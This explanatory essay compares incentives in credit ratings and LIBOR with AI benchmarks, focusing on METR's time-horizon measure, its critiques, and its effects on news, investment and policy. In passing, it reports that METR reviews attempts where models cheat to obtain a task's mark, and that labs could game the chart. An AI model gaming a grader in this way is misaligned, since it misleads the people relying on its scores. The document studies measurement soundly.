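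But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways the data don't capture. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the corporate bond market, corrected for such differences, and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. They favour the view that agencies protect their reputations. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, did.

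The reputation view is more plausible for corporate bonds than the crisis suggests. Thousands of companies issue them, so no one customer matters much to an agency. Companies publish accounts, and agencies have about a century of defaults to learn from. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the Federal Reserve, looked in 2003 for signs that agencies delayed bad news to please large issuers and concluded that reputation mattered more. In mortgage securities, by contrast, 12 banks arranged 80 per cent of the subprime deals in an SEC sample cited by Bolton and colleagues, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a large part of its business. The securities were also new, so it could be years before anyone knew whether the ratings were any good.

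The same agencies, charging the same way, seem to have done a tolerable job in one market and a terrible one in another. Having issuers pay for ratings tempts agencies to inflate them, and how much harm this does seems to depend on how large the issuers are and how hard the product is to check.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. It required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards, created an SEC office to inspect the credit rating agencies, and made the raters easier to sue.

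Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, concludes that most of this failed. Bank regulators did the best job. Banks may still look at ratings, but they must also do their own analysis and record it. Money market funds had needed top short-term ratings for 97 per cent of their holdings, but their boards must now decide whether a security "presents minimal credit risks". Elsewhere, federal law still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some highway loans, and Dodd-Frank didn't apply to state law or foreign regulators. Investors also kept ratings in their own rules. In 2015 CalPERS, California's public pension fund, added a rule that named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as its only authorised agencies. The Progressive Policy Institute pointed out that when the Federal Reserve set out to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic, its eligibility rules referred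 to ratings.

The attempt to make rating agencies liable failed almost immediately. Dodd-Frank exposed them to lawsuits over ratings that issuers printed in official sale documents, so the agencies refused permission to print them. Another rule required issuers of many asset-backed securities to disclose their ratings, so new sales stalled, and the SEC promptly let issuers leave the ratings out. Partnoy cites research that ratings after Dodd-Frank were lower and gave more false warnings, and that downgrades were less informative. Fear of punishment may have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Moody's was still highly profitable in 2015, with an operating margin of 42 per cent.

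The boldest proposal, from Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker, would have stopped issuers from choosing their rater. A board would have assigned an agency to each new structured security, a category that includes mortgage securities and CDOs. An agency would then have had nothing to gain by being lenient, because the issuer could not reward it with the next deal. The Senate approved the proposal 64 to 35, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only required the SEC to study the matter and set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. Insurance Journal (2011) noted that the act did little about the conflict of interest created by issuers paying for their own ratings. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and the commission held a public discussion in 2013, but it never put the system into effect.

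Bolton and colleagues analyse a more modest fix, which New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, negotiated with the three agencies in 2008. Issuers would pay up front, whatever rating they received. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a better rating unless the law also makes them disclose every rating they ask for. An agency paid up front may also put less work into its analysis, so somebody has to check its methods.

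Going back to having investors pay for ratings would not remove the bias. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Raymond McDaniel, then the head of Moody's, telling his board in 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". McDaniel explained that issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades of bonds they already own. A fund manager allowed to buy only AAA assets may also welcome a generous AAA rating on a bond that pays a little more interest.

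### How banks set LIBOR, and bent it

The banks that benefited from LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, supplied the number themselves, so they didn't have to buy a favourable one. From 1986 their trade association, the British Bankers' Association, published LIBOR as a measure of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. By 2012 contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, including mortgages, company loans and derivatives. The interest on a loan might be set at "LIBOR plus 2 per cent" so that it moved with the market.

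Each working day, staff at a panel of banks stated the rate at which they believed their bank could borrow just before 11 o'clock. The banks didn't have to borrow anything. In 2008 the dollar panel had 16 banks, and the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the rest.

Discarding the highest and lowest answers limited how far one bank could move LIBOR, but didn't prevent it from doing so. Suppose a bank's honest answer of 3.00 per cent would fall in the middle group, but it reports 3.10 instead. Its answer is now among the four highest and is discarded, and the lowest of the answers previously discarded there, say 3.04, replaces it in the average. LIBOR rises by an eighth of the difference between 3.00 and 3.04, or 0.005 percentage points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that increase is worth $125,000.

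In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about $450 million. The British regulator had found at least 257 requests, made between 2005 and 2009, for submissions to LIBOR and its euro equivalent that would favour traders' positions. Some came from traders at other banks. The financial crisis gave banks another reason to misreport. Each bank's submission was public, and a high one suggested that other banks thought it might fail, so Barclays managers told staff to keep the figures down. Discarding the highest and lowest submissions does not protect the rate when many banks shade theirs in the same direction. The City of Baltimore, which held contracts that paid it more when LIBOR was higher, was among those that sued. Banks eventually paid around $9 billion in fines worldwide.

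The criminal cases showed how little there was to check a bank's answer against. Since the question was hypothetical, several answers might have been honest on the same morning. A London jury convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2025 because the trial judge had told jurors that a submission influenced by a trading interest could not be a genuine answer. The court held that the jury should have decided whether the submissions were genuine.

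### Why replacing LIBOR took so long

After the Barclays case, the British government first tried to repair LIBOR. It made submitting rates a regulated activity and brought in a new administrator, while IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published principles for financial benchmarks. But by then banks did very little of the lending that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that for one currency and loan length, banks had made only fifteen suitable transactions in the previous year. The panel banks wanted to stop submitting estimates, and Bailey announced that the authority would not make them continue after 2021.

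By April 2018 there was a better alternative to LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). It is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, a market then worth several hundred billion dollars a day. People still had good reasons to wait before switching. A company that borrowed at LIBOR wanted a derivative that also used LIBOR, because otherwise the two wouldn't cancel out, and its bank reasoned the same way. Each party wanted the others to switch first. Meanwhile, they kept signing LIBOR contracts, many of which would outlast the rate and had no useful provisions for its disappearance.

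The rates also measured different things. LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail, while SOFR includes almost none, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR without an adjustment would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The industry agreed on fixed additions to SOFR, about 0.26 percentage points for three-month dollar loans, and in 2022 Congress passed a law to convert contracts that had no workable alternative. Banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023. The administrator kept publishing a synthetic version, calculated by formula, for old contracts until September 2024, more than twelve years after the Barclays settlement.

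### Where the comparison with AI holds

Ratings shopping can affect any score that the measured party sees before the public does. A laboratory that runs its model on ten benchmarks and publishes only the four best results is shopping, even if it pays nobody. This is called selective disclosure. As with mortgage securities, the laboratory gains more when the tests disagree more and when readers take scores at face value. Paying the evaluator adds a different pressure, which should be worst when a few big customers provide most of the evaluator's income. This is relevant to Arena, which earns revenue from the laboratories it ranks.

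A number has a regulatory licence only if a rule or contract requires it. The EU's threshold for training compute is such a rule, but nobody sells the compute figure, so there is no seller who could be lenient. A law that required a passing grade from an approved private evaluator would be much closer to the meat example. LIBOR's slow phase-out is a weaker guide, at least for now, because an investor could stop following METR's time horizon tomorrow without rewriting any contracts, whereas a company with a thirty-year loan tied to LIBOR could not.

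A bond either pays or defaults, on dates that everyone knows in advance, so researchers could eventually show that the generous AAA ratings were worse than the strict ones, though too late to prevent the crash. Many AI scores can't be checked this way. A model's rank on a leaderboard, like a bank's answer to the LIBOR question, doesn't predict any particular event. Some capability scores are easier to test, since a company can see whether a model that does well at programming benchmarks also fixes its software. A score for the risk of a rare disaster is much harder to test. Years without a disaster would be consistent with a good score, a bad score or luck, so an evaluator could be too generous for a long time before anyone had evidence of it.

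## What does the best-known measure of AI progress measure?

A benchmark score of 70 per cent means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. METR wanted a unit that outsiders already understand, so it measures models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR needs a set of tasks, people who are timed doing them, repeated attempts by the model, and a curve that relates the human times to the model's results. Critics have questioned each of these components.

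### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest are single steps that take a person a few seconds, and the longest are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours or more. Tasks of intermediate length include looking up a fact, writing a function, training a classifier and solving a cybersecurity puzzle. Each task comes with a program that marks the answer.

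METR hires professionals to do the tasks first. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, these professionals have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions and tools as the models, and try to finish as fast as they can. METR leaves out attempts where the person gives up, submits a wrong answer or runs out of time after eight hours. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 per cent of the current tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had too few valid successes.

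Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it run commands and edit files, and launches six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model got the mark by cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

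Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even.

Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 0.7. Doubling a task's length then roughly halves the odds of success. On an eight-hour task the odds are one to two, a 33 per cent chance. On a two-hour task they are two to one, and on a one-hour task they are four to one, or 80 per cent, so this model's 80 per cent horizon is about one hour. In the 2025 paper the 80 per cent horizons were about five times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, so the typical slope was a little gentler than here.

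The same formula would put the 99 per cent horizon at two and a half minutes, but METR doesn't publish such figures. One of the paper's main authors explained why in an article for METR. An estimate at 99 per cent would need about 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score 99 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

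A model with a 50 per cent success rate tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. A model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent. A user who knew which tasks a model could do would find it much more dependable than "50 per cent" suggests, but the horizon doesn't identify those tasks.

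### The record so far

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, METR conceded that the best agents still couldn't carry out substantial projects alone or even reliably handle a remote assistant's work.

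METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives some of its estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post by Cotra, a researcher who had recently joined METR.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
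| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The intervals are too wide to compare models with similar results. On the original tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's author wrote of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last one.

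The ranges widen at the top because strong models fail too few tasks for METR to estimate precisely where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

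Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for existing models. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though the models had not changed. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days.

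The update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. But METR had already reported a shorter doubling time of 89 days in January, for a different set of tasks and models, so the new figure of about 110 days isn't evidence of further acceleration.

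The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows a speed-up. This index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score without converting it into human time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, points out that the index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for getting things right, because a computer can check the answers. The recent pace may therefore be specific to work that can be checked this way.

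### Whose four hours?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the data on how long tasks take people is so poor that the chart "cannot be saved". METR found many of the people it timed through its employees' professional contacts. The 97 mid-length tasks in the original set had 286 successful attempts, or about three each. METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly, and the bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. In a separate test on problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If that holds more widely, a "five-hour" task may take someone who knows the project an hour.

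METR accepts much of this and defines the unit accordingly. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. This makes the comparison fair, since the model hasn't seen it either. But an employer usually wants to compare the model with staff who already know the code, and for that comparison the published horizons are too long.

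Some of METR's choices push the figures the other way. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who fail at a task would mostly have needed longer than those who succeed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results and found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Witkin had complained that METR treats the human times as exact when calculating its intervals, and had expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler added it, the intervals widened by only 14 per cent. The wider intervals account for random error, but if METR's testers were consistently slow or fast, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

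The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays the same. Witkin had already argued that the errors may not be uniform. Knowing a project might save hours on a long task but almost nothing on a ten-second one. METR would then have overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, making progress look faster than it is. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make progress look slower than it is, but the public data can't settle whether this happened.

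Neither bias seems large enough to matter much for the trend since 2019. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with length would barely change the slope. The recent trend is more vulnerable to error because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks in January, and those 31 tasks separate the newest models from one another. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of METR's author, pointed out that a consistent mistake in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

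Witkin also objects that some models may have seen the answers. About a third of the mid-length task families he could identify had public solutions, which could have been in the training data. *How to game the METR plot* adds that laboratories could train directly on similar tasks. New tasks partly solve the problem of memorised answers, and models continued to do well on the ones METR introduced in November. But laboratories could still train on the same kinds of problem.

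### Does an extra hour always mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. It rises fairly steadily, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

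Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's, and it moved some models' horizons outside METR's published intervals. Most of these changes affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now mainly of historical interest. They didn't challenge the exponential trend, and when they plotted the models' estimated abilities without using human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's. So METR's straight-line assumption seems to have tracked ability at software tasks well, even where it gave the wrong horizons in minutes.

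Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. A claim that capability grows "exponentially" therefore depends on the scale somebody picked. This is right about capability in general, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the time humans need for the tasks models can do has grown exponentially, because an hour is a real unit, even if METR measures that time roughly.

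The choice of curve made little difference in one test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two produced similar model rankings and similar horizons. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not as an explanation of why models fail on longer problems.

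Extrapolation is riskier than any of this. The 2025 paper's long-run trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the November pace, models would go from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, reaching that horizon in September 2027. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should keep getting harder at the same rate, since the scale could have another flat stretch or a steep one. Human time also predicts AI success better for some kinds of tasks than for others. It was a poor predictor for questions about videos, and METR's author mentions a set of freelance programming jobs in which price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't predict success at all.

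### Tidy tasks and real work

METR can only score a task automatically if it has a clear right answer. Most of its original tasks also involved no other people, rarely punished a single mistake, and took place in an environment that changed only when the model changed it. METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how far they departed from this pattern. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half, a result he would have made the headline. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains. The horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

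The November update included work that requires judgement. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The better designs had still moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in work like this to remain difficult to establish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar limit at Epoch AI, where six models tried tasks from the organisation's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

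The best evidence on real work comes from inside the AI laboratories. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished research tasks from its staff. In October, they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

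Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from OpenAI and Google with the length of task that METR's chart implies AI can complete with 80 per cent success. For the same models, the implied horizon was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the implied horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's result and 177 times Google's. These ratios put the observed horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents and about nine for Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

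One of Naam's objections to the comparison is that it relies on estimated horizons. METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and any error in that conversion carries through to the ratios. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that released data, which would help explain the gap between OpenAI's agents and the best model anywhere, but not the 33-fold gap for OpenAI's own models.

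The most serious of the three problems is impossible tasks. Staff may give an agent work that it has no permission to do, or that nobody has described properly. If a fifth of all tasks were like that, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80 per cent, however short the tasks were. The same problem stops METR from estimating a 99 per cent horizon, and it makes comparisons at 80 per cent much less reliable than comparisons at 50 per cent.

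By OpenAI's figures, its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon was probably between two and three hours. The best public models reached 27 hours on METR's tasks, about ten times as long. The models and the tasks differ, so this ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The gap is still large, though far smaller than 133-fold, and it suggests that a horizon from METR's tasks greatly overstates the length of job a company can hand over with even odds of success.

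The growth rates are closer. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, a rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months corresponds to one and a half doublings of the horizon, or one every four to five months. METR's figure is one every 3.6 months. This is some evidence that the pace METR measures on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones, even though the level doesn't. However, OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they handed over during those months, and Naam's slower growth at 80 per cent is evidence against this.

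### What a long horizon leaves open

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work unattended, but models are usually several times faster than a person when they succeed. The tasks behind the original chart also didn't involve any conversation with a manager or colleague. METR's author says there is therefore no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the usual feedback from a boss.

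A model needs more than a long time horizon to replace a worker. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Doubling a model's horizon doesn't halve the supervision it needs, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code that passes every test can still need hours of work before a colleague would accept it.

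Finding out how much AI speeds up a worker requires measuring it directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, each with one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small and covered only one task, but it measured time saved, which is what an employer or a forecaster of AI research needs to know.

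The horizon is least informative about danger. Nguyen and Fithian mention that Jacob Steinhardt compared it with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped direct the world's attention to climate change. But carbon dioxide itself warms the planet, whereas skill at software tasks does harm only in combination with other factors, such as the model's tendencies, who is using it and what safeguards are in place. Two models with the same horizon could differ completely in whether they deceive their users or help with a cyberattack. A longer horizon is still a reason to check those factors more carefully, and METR prioritizes measurements that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI.

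## How do AI metrics shape news, investment and law?

Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of April 2026, which The Star carried in full, describes METR's time horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably". The published figures are for a 50% chance of success, which few people would call reliable. Roose also explains the chart as a way to learn how long agents can work before they get stuck, although its hours measure how long the tasks take human testers. The article also warns that people read far too much into the chart, so these errors come from fitting a paragraph-long definition into a newspaper sentence, not from carelessness.

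### From a paper to a policy brief

Some of the meaning had been lost well before that, when people shared the chart on social media. The 2025 paper was about software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that the posts made a claim about tasks in general that wasn't in the paper. None of the posts he saw considered that progress might be different outside software.

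Written descriptions of a metric rarely include the error bars that a chart can show. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) told readers that Anthropic's newest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours. That sentence leaves out the 50% success rate and the margin of error, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours in Cotra's figures, even though Thompson had talked to METR's staff and was writing to correct misunderstandings. He also proposed a companion to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

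A month earlier, in February, MIT Technology Review had tried to correct the record with an article that called METR's chart the "most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommended the article as particularly nuanced. The magazine published a second article in November, and Newsroom America's summary of it gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, when it was seven. This error hides the acceleration, because a reader who starts from four months and hears that the doubling time is now 3.6 months will conclude that almost nothing has changed.

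*2026*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses METR's trend to argue that artificial general intelligence is already here. It extends the seven-month doubling to predict that agents will work reliably in 2028 on tasks that take an expert a day, in 2034 on tasks that take a year and in 2037 on tasks that take a century. Its starting point is cautious, since it assumes that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes when METR's 50 per cent figure for the best model was around five hours. The extrapolation is much bolder. Getting from 30 minutes to a century of working time, or about 200,000 hours, takes between 18 and 19 doublings, and METR had observed about 13 since GPT-2.

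In a January note, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Sequoia ends its essay by telling founders that the ambitious version of their roadmap has just become the realistic one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used the same trend but assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last, which makes the curve steeper than an exponential. That August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on LessWrong, reported METR's figure for GPT-5 as 25 minutes at 80 per cent success. One reply pointed out that the scenario's line reached four hours by the end of the year. No model came close to that. More than a year later, Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle in real work by a factor of 111, a number with the same weaknesses as his 33-fold gap for METR's chart. The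 scenario was right that the doubling time would shorten. Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, which turned a trend with wide error bars into a story with specific dates.

Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* for policymakers. He suggests that an overworked official with time to track only one indicator should arguably choose this chart. His key message is that AI's ability to solve complex software tasks without human oversight is growing exponentially, and that the best models can solve tasks that take people eight hours or more. Fox keeps the word "software", which many others dropped. He promises the nuances later in the piece, but an overworked official is the reader least likely to get that far.

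### Does the chart move markets?

Roose thought it might be "only a slight exaggeration" to say, as others had, that METR's chart was holding up the global stock market. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that many people saw the chart as the main defense against talk of an AI bubble. Neither offers market evidence, and no study appears to have tested whether prices move when METR publishes an estimate.

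Such a study would be hard to do well because METR publishes its estimate for a model soon after the release, when investors are also taking in prices, product announcements and other test results. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which sets out a design for studying how news of AI capabilities affects share prices, faced a similar problem. It doesn't list CNBC's coverage of one announcement as a separate event, because the coverage came a day before the market's response and listing it would have counted the same shock twice.

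*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares American companies whose shares tend to move with AI news to companies whose shares don't. In the three trading days around 29 model releases from leading developers, the first group's shares returned about 1.1 percentage points more than the second's. Around 36 releases from other developers, the difference was about 0.3 points. So investors seem to care whether a model is near the frontier, but they could have learned that from the developer's announcement or from trying the product, rather than from a metric.

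*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a metric affects markets. It examines interest rates on long-term US government bonds around 47 model releases, and whether their movements were related to the models' scores on Arena, then called LMArena. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that rates fell when the top laboratories released models, by a total of 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. Björkegren found a similar fall around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run, but a rise of about the same size around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the two roughly cancelled out. Neither a model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model of the day made a meaningful difference. However, he used scores from August 2025 rather than those investors saw at the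 time, and 47 events may be too few to detect a modest effect.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the Chinese model's benchmark scores came out on 20 January 2025, but share prices mostly moved between the 24th and the 27th, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 17 per cent. Investors were reacting above all to the claim that DeepSeek had trained the model very cheaply, which might mean lower demand for chips. When Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was released in July 2026, both its scores and its prices were close to those of frontier models. Nvidia fell only 4.6 per cent, while two Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35 and 17 per cent. Taboga treats these findings as descriptive, because company earnings came out in both periods and the conflict between the United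 States and Iran flared up in the second.

In both cases investors seem to have asked who would sell more and who would sell less. A time horizon doesn't show that, so it is unlikely to be supporting the whole market. It could still have a gradual effect if pension funds and bank analysts take it as evidence that years of spending on data centres will pay off. A study of three-day windows would miss that effect.

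The panic of February 2026 is a poor example of the chart's power. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer cited METR's doubling time in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), an essay about the coming loss of office jobs. It was viewed more than 80 million times on X, according to Olson's *The AI panic ignores something important* (2026). Software shares lost about $1 trillion that month, but the loss came before the essay. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) described the rout on 5 February, and the shorter version of Shumer's essay that Fortune printed six days later, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), mentions the loss as something that had already happened. The shorter version also omits METR but keeps Shumer's story of leaving his computer for four hours and returning to finished work.

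### Could the curve fulfil itself, as Moore's law did?

Roose and Thompson both compare METR's chart to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, half the original rate, but people still call the trend Moore's law and remember it as constant.

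The forecast became a plan because no company can make a better chip alone. It needs finer printing equipment, purer chemicals and new design software from different suppliers. Each of these takes years to develop and is nearly useless if the others arrive late. From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, brought engineers together to write a shared roadmap. It gave the size of components for each future generation and the year that generation was due, listed what every kind of supplier would have to deliver by then, and marked the problems nobody knew how to solve. Companies in Europe and Asia joined later in the decade. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

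Belief in Moore's law wasn't enough to sustain it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. By 2016, when the industry published the last edition of its international roadmap, shrinking components had become so hard and expensive that only a few companies were still trying.

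Some of the same conditions exist in AI. Sequoia tells founders to plan products around METR's curve. Roose writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". He gives no example of a decision that depended on METR's number, and the companies would want better models and more computing power even if METR had never existed. Nguyen and Fithian are more cautious about the chart's effect on investors, writing that it convinced many people of AI's exponential advance and only "presumably" of its future returns.

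METR's time horizon is less likely than chip density to become a self-fulfilling trend, because companies cannot use it to divide up the work. An engineer can design a chip to have a certain density, and a supplier who knows that density can work out what to build. But METR measures a model's horizon after training, so nobody can design a model to have a 60-hour horizon, and a chip factory could not use that target to decide what to deliver or when. Laboratories also keep their plans from one another, whereas the roadmap was valuable only because companies shared theirs. Computing power is a better candidate for a self-fulfilling trend, because companies order chips, buildings and electricity years ahead on the assumption that others will keep doing so as well.

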